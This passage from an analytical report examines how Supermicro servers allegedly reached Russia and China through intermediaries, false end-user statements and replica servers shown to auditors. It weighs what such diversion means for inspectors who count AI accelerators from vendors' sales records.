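| Period | Length | Supermicro products shipped to Russia | Average per month |
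|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2020, to February 23, 2022 | 25.8 months | $60.7 million | $2.4 million |
| February 24, 2022, to June 30, 2024 | 28.2 months | about $210 million | $7.4 million |

Average monthly shipments rose by a factor of about 3.2. Most of the increase came in 2023, when shipments reached $126.6 million, or $10.6 million a month. They averaged about $5.1 million a month in the rest of the period after the invasion.

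Hindenburg also says that shipments in 2023 were 9.6 times those of 2021, but its own figure for 2021, $15.15 million, gives a ratio of 8.4. Shipments were also low in 2021, compared with an average of about $3.3 million a month in the rest of the period before the invasion. Comparing the full periods before and after the invasion is fairer, though it shows a smaller increase.

Supermicro's statement and these figures can both be true. Hindenburg acknowledges that Supermicro appears to have stopped exporting directly to Russia. Before the invasion, three-quarters of the goods came from Supermicro, its subsidiaries and two large outside exporters. Afterwards, ten outside exporters handled two-thirds of the shipments and more than 220 others handled the rest. If Supermicro sold a server to a Turkish distributor in 2023 and the distributor resold it to a buyer in Moscow, Russian customs would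 record an import, but Supermicro's ledger would show a Turkish sale and no Russian revenue.

Supermicro had warned investors about this lack of information in general terms, listing "limited visibility into sales of our products by our channel partners" among the risks of selling abroad.

Supermicro had also described its Russian sales before the invasion as immaterial, and the customs records support this. The $15.15 million shipped in 2021 equals about 0.6 percent of the company's 2022 sales outside the United States. The $126.6 million shipped in 2023 equals 4.9 percent of that year's sales outside the United States, enough that someone at the company might have noticed unusual demand from nearby countries if the goods were new and Supermicro sold them to distributors in those countries. The customs records don't establish either condition.

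Checking buyers against sanctions lists would have caught few of these shipments. Hindenburg counted at least 46 companies that handled Russia-bound Supermicro goods after the invasion and were on US sanctions lists or watchlists by August 2024, but only nine appear to have handled such goods after they were listed. Nearly all the exporters were new to this trade, since just eight had shipped Supermicro products to Russia before the war. A vendor would have had to look for other warning signs, such as a newly formed company placing large orders.

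Other reporters found the same pattern with other brands. Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022) describes Azu International, which was registered in Turkey in March 2022 and began shipping US computer parts to Russia a week later. Russian customs records show that it sent at least $20 million of components in seven months.

### The supply of Niagara Computers

Niagara Computers, a Moscow distributor, received more Supermicro goods after the invasion than any other Russian importer. Hindenburg Research puts the total at $46.3 million between June 2022 and December 2023. Niagara had been selling Supermicro products for many years, judging by certificates on its website that go back to 1999.

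Trade records show Supermicro exporting directly to Niagara until February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Supermicro booked its last Russian revenue a day earlier, but customs may have recorded the last shipment after Supermicro booked the sale.

From July 2022 to February 2023, a California company called Business Development International shipped more than $5.8 million of Supermicro products to Niagara. The California company's chief executive was also Niagara's chairman and majority shareholder. Hindenburg matched the names in American and Russian records, and the California company's finance chief confirmed by phone that they were the same person.

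Three Turkish companies then took over. The largest, Koc Gemicilik, registered about six weeks before the invasion and shipped $32.1 million of Supermicro products to Niagara between March and December 2023. The other two registered within two months of the invasion and together shipped $8.3 million during 2023. In total, the four companies shipped $46.2 million, nearly everything that Niagara received.

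What these records don't show is how the four companies got the goods.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro supplied Niagara before the war | Trade records | Documented |
| The California company shipped goods to Niagara | Trade records | Documented |
| The same person ran both companies | Corporate records and the finance chief's confirmation | Documented |
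| The Turkish companies shipped goods to Niagara | Trade records | Documented |
| Supermicro sold those goods to any of the four exporters | Business ties and a nearby office, but no invoice | Inferred |
| Supermicro knew the goods would go to Russia | The same ties, and the newness of the Turkish companies | Inferred |
| The goods went into a Russian supercomputer | Niagara's description of an earlier project | Inferred |

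Hindenburg has more evidence of business ties to Supermicro for the California company than for the Turkish ones. The California company's office was less than two miles from Supermicro's headquarters, though it seems to have been a co-working space. Its finance chief had held the same job at Viatech, a distributor that described its relationship with Supermicro as "almost insanely intimate". Supermicro's website still listed Viatech as an authorized partner for Ukraine and Kazakhstan in August 2024, although Viatech had applied to close down in December 2022. These ties make it plausible that Supermicro knew the people involved, but the California company could have bought Supermicro products from a distributor without Supermicro's knowledge.

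If Supermicro did sell to the California company, Supermicro's ledger would show a domestic sale, and an inspector using it would have counted the servers as being in the United States. The California company, rather than Supermicro, would have been the exporter. Its export filings might show whether it declared Russia as the destination, but Hindenburg does not cite them.

The Turkish companies could have bought from Supermicro, from one of its distributors, or from someone clearing out an old data center. Hindenburg argues that their recent registration and lack of trading history would have been an "unmissable" warning in even a basic check, but this is persuasive only if Supermicro dealt with them directly.

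Niagara's website lists a supercomputer at the Kurchatov Institute among its notable projects. The institute is a state research center whose work includes nuclear weapons, and it went on a US watchlist in September 2022. None of the trade records cited shows where a server went after Niagara, so the goods could have gone to the institute or to any other customer.

The evidence of a link to Supermicro is better for Beiliande, a distributor that Supermicro listed as an authorized partner. Beiliande shipped about $10.25 million of Supermicro products to Russia from Shenzhen and Hong Kong between November 2022 and November 2023. A subsidiary of another authorized partner shipped $71,250. Together, these shipments make up about 5 percent of the $210 million. An authorized partner is likely to buy from the manufacturer, so an inspector could reasonably start with Supermicro's records of sales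 to these two companies.

### Weaknesses in the Russian figures

The $210 million is the value that importers or exporters declared to customs, not what Supermicro received. Hindenburg Research suggests that the true revenue for Supermicro or the intermediaries could be several times higher, because sanctions and shortages had pushed up prices in Russia. Supermicro's own revenue seems more likely to have been below $210 million, because the price a Moscow importer pays includes every intermediary's profit, unless the importer declared too low a value.

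Higher prices would also make the number of servers appear to have grown more than it did. If intermediaries' markups had doubled the price of each machine, the $7.4 million a month after the invasion would have bought as much hardware as $3.7 million did before it. The number of machines would then have risen by about 60 percent rather than tripled.

The records may leave out some shipments because Tradesparq lacks access to the customs databases of some countries and to records of trade between some pairs of countries. Shipments of Supermicro products to Kazakhstan rose by 565 percent in 2022 and another 19.5 percent in 2023. Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union, so servers can cross between them without an ordinary import declaration. Some of the additional products may have ended up in Russia without being counted in the $210 million.

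The total could also include duplicates. Hindenburg searched for Supermicro's name as exporter, importer and brand, and one shipment could appear in more than one search or in two countries' records. Hindenburg says it sorted the results with pivot tables, but it does not explain how it removed duplicates.

Some of the goods may have been old. A distributor could have sold stock it bought before the war, or a Turkish trader could have bought used servers from a European data center. Supermicro might have sold such a server in Germany in 2019 without knowing that it would reach Moscow four years later. The few entries that name a processor mostly list what seem to be older Intel and AMD models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

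Those processors are also not AI accelerators. Most entries have vague descriptions such as "server platforms", "motherboards" or "computing machines". If the 45,000 transactions produced the totals for both periods, their average value was about

($60.7 million + $210 million) / 45,000 ≈ $6,000

That average is far below the $300,000 to $500,000 assumed earlier for a server with eight accelerators. A few of the machines could still have been very expensive, and some of the transactions may have had nothing to do with Russia. Even so, there is no good basis for converting the $210 million into a number of accelerators.

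Hindenburg also reports that 62.8 percent of the goods by value, or $131.9 million, fell under customs code 8471.50. The US government includes this code on a list of 50 high-priority items that Russia seeks for its weapons. The code covers processing units in general and could include an ordinary office server, so the classification alone does not show that the Russian military received the goods.

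### The 2006 guilty plea over Iran

Supermicro had broken US export law through an intermediary once before. In September 2006 it pleaded guilty to a felony and paid a $150,000 fine. According to the US attorney's press release, reprinted in LawFuel's *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items*, the company admitted selling 300 motherboards to Super Net, a Dubai company, in December 2001 and January 2002, knowing that they would go on to Iran. The press release gives the price as $27,600, while The Register (2006) reported $50,000. The lower figure is probably right, because Burns (2006), in *Supermicro Pays the Price for Illegal Exports to Iran*, valued the shipment at just under $30,000.

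The Commerce Department brought a separate civil case over six exports between September 2001 and March 2003. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proposed Charging Letter* alleges 12 violations:

- six exports of servers, motherboards and chassis to Iran, through the United Arab Emirates, without the required license
- three sales in which Supermicro knew, or had reason to know, that the goods would go to Iran
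- three false or misleading declarations to the US government that the exports needed no license

Supermicro settled that case for $125,400 without admitting or denying the allegations. That was 95 percent of the maximum penalty, which was $11,000 per violation, or $132,000 in total. It paid another $179,327 to settle with the Treasury Department, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Supermicro's senior director of strategic sales agreed to pay $60,000 over related shipments, according to *BIS Fines Supermicro Employee $60,000 for Exports to Iran* (ExportLawBlog, 2007). Super Net never answered the charges and lost its US export privileges for five years.

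A ledger entry for 300 motherboards sold to Dubai would have been accurate, even though the seller knew they would end up elsewhere. The Commerce Department alleged false statements in export declarations, which a financial auditor might read only as proof of shipment.

Chief executive Charles Liang told the New York Times in 2008 that Supermicro had been "a new company and didn't know every regulation." His explanation is hard to reconcile with the guilty plea. Supermicro was eight years old when it sold the motherboards, and prosecutors quoted by The Register said the company agreed that it had known about the embargo. Supermicro did introduce a new export control program in February 2004, before prosecutors charged it. The government monitored its exports from then on and had found no further violations by the time of the plea.

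The plea makes the Russian allegations somewhat more plausible because it shows that people at Supermicro once used a foreign buyer to reach a forbidden market. But those sales took place more than 20 years before the Russian shipments, and past conduct can't replace the missing invoices as evidence. Supermicro has not admitted knowing that intermediaries would send its products to Russia after the invasion.

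### Supermicro's response and the lack of a public case

When Hindenburg Research published its report, Supermicro declined to discuss it with Quartz, saying that it doesn't respond to rumors or speculation. Quartz was unable to confirm Hindenburg's findings for itself. The Special Committee later said it found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, although its review of exports was limited.

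Hindenburg also criticized Supermicro's published export policy, which the company had not updated since 2020. In August 2024, the policy's list of sanctioned or high-risk places still included Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Crimea, but not Russia or China. The company may have used a newer list internally, but a distributor who checked the website would have found no warning about Russia.

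In a July 2026 letter to customers, Supermicro's chief revenue officer called managing "a multi-tier distribution model" a challenge for the whole industry and described the company's compliance program as robust (Thauberger, 2026, in *Taiwan Business Update*). Other server makers plausibly face the same difficulty, but that doesn't answer the specific questions about Niagara's suppliers.

Supermicro does not appear to have faced a public charge or penalty over Russia by late 2026. After the March 2026 indictment over China, Gerut reviewed the company's history of export violations and described the Iranian cases but no Russian one. Supermicro warns in its *2025 Form 10K* (2025) that it is subject to government inquiries and investigations, but does not say in that warning which countries they concern. An investigation could be under way unannounced, so the lack of a known case is only weak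 evidence that Supermicro did nothing wrong.

The US government has sanctioned some of the other companies. In September 2023 it sanctioned Vneshekostil, a Russian importer that received about $29.4 million of Supermicro products, most of them through a Hong Kong company formed seven weeks after the invasion. In June 2024 it sanctioned Koc Gemicilik for its role in smuggling restricted goods to Russia. These sanctions support the claim that the intermediaries were moving restricted goods, but they don't show who sold them the goods.

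### Correcting a ledger with customs records

Customs records could help an inspector move servers to the right country in a count based on sales. Suppose a vendor's ledger shows 500 servers sold to Turkey in a year and none to Russia, while Russian customs recorded 180 of the vendor's servers arriving from Turkey. If those 180 were among the 500, the corrected figures are

Turkey: 500 − 180 = 320

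Russia: 0 + 180 = 180

The total is still 500. But if 60 of the 180 were used machines that the vendor had sold to German customers years earlier, Turkey would still have 380 of the 500, and the inspector would need to subtract 60 from Germany's count. The inspector could tell the two cases apart from serial numbers, but not from a customs entry for "computing machines".

Trade records can sometimes also reveal a seller's own shipments. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia Acer ships computer hardware after saying it would suspend business* describes records of Acer equipment reaching Russia through the company's wholly owned Swiss subsidiary. Those shipments did not break Taiwanese or Swiss sanctions at the time, but they should have appeared somewhere in the Acer group's books. After Supermicro's direct exports stopped, the exporters in the Russian data were other companies.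 To find out where those companies got the goods, an inspector would need Supermicro's invoices and its distributors' resale records, with serial numbers to connect them.

A government that left accelerators out of its national declaration could also leave them out of its own customs records, or stop sharing those records with inspectors. It would have less control over the exporting country's records. If Turkish customs recorded 180 servers leaving for Russia and Russian customs recorded only 100 arriving, an inspector could ask about the other 80, although some might still be on the way. The comparison would fail if the exporter had falsely declared a different destination, because both countries' records would then omit the shipment to Russia.

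## Servers sold to one buyer and allegedly diverted to China

Supermicro's goods reached Russia through distributors, and nobody has shown that anyone at the company knew where they were going. In March 2026, US prosecutors made the more serious allegation that a Supermicro co-founder and a sales manager arranged for a customer to pose as the user of servers meant for China.

The buyer on a server's invoice may not be the end user, the party that will operate it. This can be innocent, as when a leasing company buys servers for a bank. When someone diverts a server, the stated end user or destination is false, but the sale can still look legitimate in the seller's books because the buyer exists, orders real servers, takes delivery on the recorded date and pays the full price.

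Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between checking where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. A Chinese company might rent computing time on servers in another country, which US rules generally allow, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A record that places those servers in that country is correct, even though the user is Chinese. In the scheme that prosecutors describe, the records misstated both the user and the location.

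### The US indictment

A federal court unsealed the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun on March 19, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment and states that every fact in the summary should be treated as an allegation.

According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then sent them to China in disguised packaging. To get the orders approved inside Supermicro, the defendants and Company-1's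 executives allegedly prepared documents that falsely named Company-1 as the end user.

The servers at issue held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 accelerators. Exporting them to China required a US license, and neither the defendants nor Supermicro had one.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Citing the indictment, Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases. If both figures are right, about 96 percent of its buying came after that fiscal year ended in June 2024.

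Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only diversion for which they give a dollar figure. The timing fits messages quoted in the indictment, including a text from Liaw to an executive at Company-1 that said, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" New export restrictions, which the US government had announced in January 2025, were due to start that day.

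Companies often hurry to ship goods before a new rule takes effect, which can be legal, so that message is weak evidence by itself. Other messages look worse for Liaw. In March 2025 the executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and he replied with crying emojis. Prosecutors chose these excerpts, and the full conversations may support a more innocent reading.

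### Replica servers

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits to check whether the customer still had the servers, according to the account of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and undermine the audits. These internal audits were separate from BDO's audit of Supermicro's accounts.

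Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro employee to carry out an audit in late 2024. The indictment also describes false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for it by filling rented warehouses with non-working replicas of Supermicro servers, because the real ones had already gone to China. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. In December the conspirators allegedly used some of the same replicas to try to pass a US Commerce Department inspection.

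This is awkward for anyone who plans to verify a sales record by visiting the buyer. Baker's formula for random inspections assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. If a replica stands in its place and the inspector recognizes it only with probability d, the formula becomes

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − d × M/N)

where M of the N listed chips are missing and p is the desired chance of finding a gap. With 5 percent missing, replicas that fool the inspector nine times out of ten raise the number of checks needed for a 90 percent chance from 45 to 460. If they always fool the inspector, no number of checks is enough.

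A warehouse containing only replicas is easier to expose. An inspector who recognizes one replica in ten would have a 90 percent chance of spotting at least one in 22 checks. But this calculation assumes that the checks are independent, and an inspector who fails to recognize the first replica will probably miss the next 21 too. Inspecting each machine closely may therefore matter more than inspecting many of them.

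### The defendants' pleas

| Defendant | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Sales manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Had not appeared in court by October 2026 |

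In March, prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in a deal with prosecutors. One was conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne.

With Sun's plea, at least part of the case no longer rests on allegation alone. The plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang conspired with him, even though a conspiracy requires more than one person, and prosecutors must still prove their case against each of them. The plea to these counts also does not settle how many of the servers reached China.

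Liaw's trial was originally due to begin in November 2026. At a hearing in June, his lawyer revealed that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the documents could be important to the defense. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the trial then moved to March 2027. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

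### The case in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a separate case that centers on a similar false statement. On June 29, 2026, authorities there detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a Taiwanese technology company. In his letter to customers two days later, Thauberger said the authorities had confirmed that Supermicro was not a target.

On August 24 prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 accelerators to China. The nine include an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of them. Supermicro said the two were former employees and that their arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

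Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold these servers only to buyers it had approved, who had to promise not to resell them to restricted parties. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes how a Taiwanese server trader obtained that approval, declared itself the end user and ordered 130 servers through a distributor, saying it would install them in Taiwan. An order of that size also required a visit to the customer's site.

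Prosecutors say that 74 of the 130 servers in the order reached China and the other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight accelerators, a record based on the declared end user would put all 1,040 accelerators in Taiwan, while by the prosecutors' account 448 would be in Taiwan and 592 in China.

Customs records might have shown a third set of locations. Of the 74 servers, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong before reaching the mainland. An inspector who corrected the sales record using only the first leg of each journey could have listed 400 accelerators in Indonesia and 64 in Japan, although none of them stayed in either country.

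### How many accelerators $2.5 billion buys

At the prices assumed earlier, $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight accelerators, Company-1's purchases come to

8 × $2.5 billion / $500,000 = 40,000 accelerators

8 × $2.5 billion / $300,000 ≈ 67,000 accelerators

This assumes that Company-1 spent all the money on such servers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that there were about 80,000 chips, which implies a price of only $250,000 for every eight. It assumes that half were B200s and estimates that all the chips together had the computing power of 141,000 H100s. By that measure, one B200 has the computing power of about two and a half H100s. If an agreement limited computing power instead of the number of chips, inspectors would therefore need to know the models too.

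Other figures in the case are hard to reconcile. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers". If fewer than 1,000 servers had cost $2.5 billion, the average price would have been more than $2.5 million. The official may have meant only servers that the FBI could trace to China. The New York prosecutors' version, last updated on March 31, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead.

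The 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit would contain about 16,900 accelerators, worth $630 million to $1.05 billion at the assumed prices. That is well under half of what Company-1 bought. Company-1 may have bought some of the servers after the audit, or the audit may have covered only some of them.

Even a message about a single order can be ambiguous. In early 2025 Liaw allegedly wrote to the Company-1 executive that Supermicro could ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. He could have meant 512 GPUs, which would fill 64 servers, or 512 servers, which would hold 4,096 GPUs. Gerut takes the message to refer to GPUs, which seems natural, but someone reconstructing a count from emails and texts could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

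### The effect on each country's count

If Company-1 sent everything to China, a count based on the declared end user assigns to Company-1's country 40,000 to 67,000 accelerators that went to China. The world total is still correct, because every server exists and appears in the record once.

The indictment, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that "most" of the servers went to China because Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use so many. Epoch AI models the diverted share as anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion.

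| Value of servers diverted | Where the figure comes from | Accelerators counted in the wrong country |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | Prosecutors' minimum for a few weeks in 2025 | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| $1.25 billion | Half of Company-1's purchases | 20,000 to 33,000 |
| $2.5 billion | All of Company-1's purchases | 40,000 to 67,000 |

Diversion like this could mislead an inspection that checks declarations against sales records. Suppose, hypothetically, that Company-1's country holds 10,000 accelerators and China holds 500,000, but the records name a false end user and so assign 50,000 of China's accelerators to Company-1's country. The records then show 60,000 for Company-1's country and 450,000 for China. Company-1's country honestly declares 10,000 and appears to be hiding 50,000, while China can leave 50,000 out of its declaration and still match the records exactly.

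The inspectors would first investigate the wrong government, which may know little about the servers if they only passed through a private warehouse. They would also misjudge the difference between the two countries' server counts by 100,000, twice the number diverted, because one count would be too high and the other too low. That error could matter more than either miscount alone if an agreement set one country's limit relative to another's.

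Comparing a server maker's supplies with its deliveries would not reveal the problem, because the false statement concerns what happened after the delivery.

Company-1 is one case among many. Epoch AI adds up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and news reports and gets nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, combines the result with evidence from the market for smuggled chips inside China, and estimates a total of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 660,000 figure is right, a count that trusted every declared end user would miss about a third of China's AI computing power.

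The range is wide largely because it depends on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but inspectors could not use it to correct a particular vendor's records.

Published sales figures could not have exposed the diversion either. Six days after the court unsealed the indictment, a shareholder sued Supermicro, Charles Liang and the finance chief, David Weigand. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Bhuva, 2026) alleges that a significant portion of Supermicro's server sales went to companies based in China. That goes further than the indictment, which places the buyer in Southeast Asia. The complaint quotes a Supermicro report that attributed growth outside the United States in the March 2024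 quarter mainly to Singapore, Taiwan, Germany and South Africa. A reader of that report could not have told whether Supermicro's records named the wrong users. Company-1's purchases that fiscal year were also only about 0.7 percent of Supermicro's sales, too small to stand out in regional totals.

### Supermicro's investigation

Supermicro (2026) announced on April 7 that two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, were leading an investigation. Angel joined the board in 2025 after nearly four decades in auditing at Deloitte, and Liu is an accountant who chairs the audit committee. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson carried out the investigation and hired the consultants AlixPartners for the forensic accounting.

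The investigation, which ended on August 20, covered the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers" who bought restricted products. Supermicro dismissed some employees and took action against others in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It did not disclose how many employees were involved or what they had done. Technical support is notable here because its staff may hear from whoever actually operates a server.

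Supermicro reported three main conclusions, and each is narrower than it may first appear:

- **Senior management.** The investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. Liaw was a senior vice president until March 2026, but the word "current" excludes him.
- **Restricted parties.** They did not find that Supermicro had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. A sale to Company-1 would fit this description even if every server went to China, unless Company-1 was itself a known restricted party.
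- **Past accounts.** They found no evidence that the potential diversion made earlier financial statements unreliable, which is plausible because Company-1 was a real customer.

Supermicro also stated that its compliance personnel had acted in good faith. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment, as Gerut describes it. It alleges that a Supermicro compliance employee was away from the warehouse during the August 2025 audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. The investigators may have rejected that allegation or judged the compliance staff as a group. Supermicro has not published enough of their findings to tell.

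There are good reasons to take the investigation seriously. Angel joined the board too late to take part in its earlier decisions, including the one to bring Liaw back. The outside advisers reported to the two directors, not management. Supermicro also had an incentive to be thorough, because prosecutors may treat a company more leniently if it cooperates and hands over evidence. In *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), defense lawyer David Rybicki said the worst outcome for the company would be an investigation that the Justice Department did not trust.

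Still, Liaw had sat on the same board until the day after his arrest. Liu chairs the committee whose independence EY had questioned in 2024, although the Special Committee later rejected EY's doubts. The investigators reported their findings to the whole board, which includes Charles Liang and his wife, Sara Liu, who founded the company with Liaw and together own about 13.5 percent of it. None of this shows that anyone influenced the findings. But Supermicro published only a short announcement, so outsiders can't check how the investigators chose the other customers, how many they examined or what evidence they found.

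The investigators' limited access to evidence was a more basic problem. They could search Supermicro's emails and company-issued phones, but they could not compel Liaw to talk, because he no longer worked there. They also could not demand records from Company-1 or the brokers. Prosecutors say the conspirators coordinated through encrypted messaging apps. If the relevant messages were on private phones, an honest investigation could easily find no evidence of what senior managers knew.

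The government is still investigating and can demand more evidence. The US attorney's office in New York has issued a grand jury subpoena for documents and information about Liaw and the others named in the indictment. The SEC has separately subpoenaed documents about Supermicro's customers, including the one in the indictment, as Gerut reported in August. A subpoena is not an accusation. Supermicro has announced the end of its own investigation, in a message that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein summed up as "nothing to see here". The company said it was cooperating with government investigations but did not mention either subpoena.

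The board has adopted all of the investigators' recommendations for improving export compliance, and the independent directors will oversee those not yet carried out. The board has a mixed record of carrying out recommendations it accepts. In 2024 it also accepted every recommendation, including one to replace Weigand, but he was still finance chief 20 months later.

### The dates of the 2024 review

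In December 2024 Supermicro's Special Committee reported no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. According to the indictment, the conspiracy began around October 2023 and Company-1 started buying servers in 2024. If that is true, one of Supermicro's directors was running a diversion scheme while the committee worked and sat on the board that accepted its recommendations.

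The committee did not necessarily overlook evidence available to it. Company-1 had bought $99.7 million worth of servers by June 2024, about 4 percent of its eventual total. Most of the alleged conduct that now looks striking came after the committee had finished, including the $510 million of diversions in spring 2025 and the replicas that August.

The committee examined 11 export transactions that EY had noted. The published summary does not name the customers, so Company-1 may not have been among them. If 2 in 100 of Supermicro's export transactions had been with Company-1, a random sample of 11 would have missed it about 80 percent of the time:

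0.98^11 ≈ 0.80

EY presumably had a reason for picking those transactions, so the sample was better than a random one for finding suspicious exports. But the committee checked whether each transaction complied with the law when it shipped, and Company-1's end-user documents were allegedly designed to pass such a check. If Company-1 was in the sample, the committee would have needed evidence from outside Supermicro to discover that the documents were false, such as proof that the servers were running somewhere else.

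The committee's finding that the compliance program appeared reasonable is more open to criticism. Supermicro's compliance staff began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024, so some people at the company may have had doubts about this customer while the committee was still collecting evidence. If they told the committee, its summary left out something important, though there may have been nothing to tell if the audit began only in December. Supermicro has not said which customers were involved in the 11 transactions or whether the committee knew about the audit, but both may come out at Liaw's trial.

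## Whether other vendors' records deserve the same doubt

An inspector checking a national declaration would need records from Dell, HPE, Nvidia and many small resellers as well as from Supermicro. Someone who thinks the Supermicro case counts against all of them might argue like this:

1. Supermicro's sales records misled on something that a chip counter needs to know.
2. The cause lies in incentives and sales channels that other vendors share.
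3. Inspectors would have little else to check the records against.
4. So vendors' records cannot support a national declaration on their own.

Premise 1 doesn't depend on the outcome of Liaw's trial. Supermicro booked revenue too early in fiscal 2015 to 2017 and later restated its accounts for those years. In 2006 it admitted selling motherboards to Dubai that it knew would go on to Iran. Its records have been wrong about dates and misleading about a destination, and the trial may show that they also gave the wrong location for tens of thousands of accelerators. But nobody has shown that Supermicro recorded a server that didn't exist or left a shipment out of its books, so the premise gives no reason to doubt other vendors' records on those points.

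### Whether Supermicro is typical

People study Supermicro because things went wrong there, which makes it a poor sample. Suppose there are 20 vendors, and each has a 10 percent chance of a scandal like this in a given decade. The chance that at least one of them has one is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

An inspector should expect to hear of a scandal at some vendor even if most vendors never have one, so the news is weak evidence about the other 19 vendors.

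Supermicro's history is also unusual. Few server makers have a conviction for illegal exports, a delisting, suppliers run by the chief executive's brothers and a co-founder under indictment. If those things explain the misleading records, premise 2 is false.

A vendor's sales records may be wrong because staff helped a bad sale through for their own gain, or because a buyer lied and the staff believed it. Other prosecutions mostly provide evidence of lying buyers.

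### One buyer and three server makers

The best comparison comes from Singapore. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports charges against three executives of the Aperia Group over purchases from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. One of them, the chief executive Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). Police also accuse a man outside the group, Li Ming, of telling Supermicro that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and lease them out.

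If the charges are right, Dell and Asus were told the same lie as Supermicro, although neither has its history or family ties. The evidence is weaker for Asus because the preliminary findings Chua describes mention only Dell and Supermicro servers going on to Malaysia.

The makers' invoices would also not have shown later resales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) describes charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Those servers would hold about 7,300 accelerators, at eight each. An inspector would have needed the records of Aperia or its buyers to learn of the resales.

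Billing records can mislead without anyone lying. AsiaOne quotes a Singaporean minister as saying that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's other billings to companies there involved no shipments into the country. Anyone who counted chips by billing address would have put far too many in Singapore.

### Hardware bought inside the United States

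In October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges of smuggling servers to China. Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents that named permitted end users and destinations. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes a January 2024 order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list that correctly indicated export-controlled GPUs. Two months after the order, an alleged conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

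That order works out to about $281,000 per server. At the same price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 accelerators if each server held eight.

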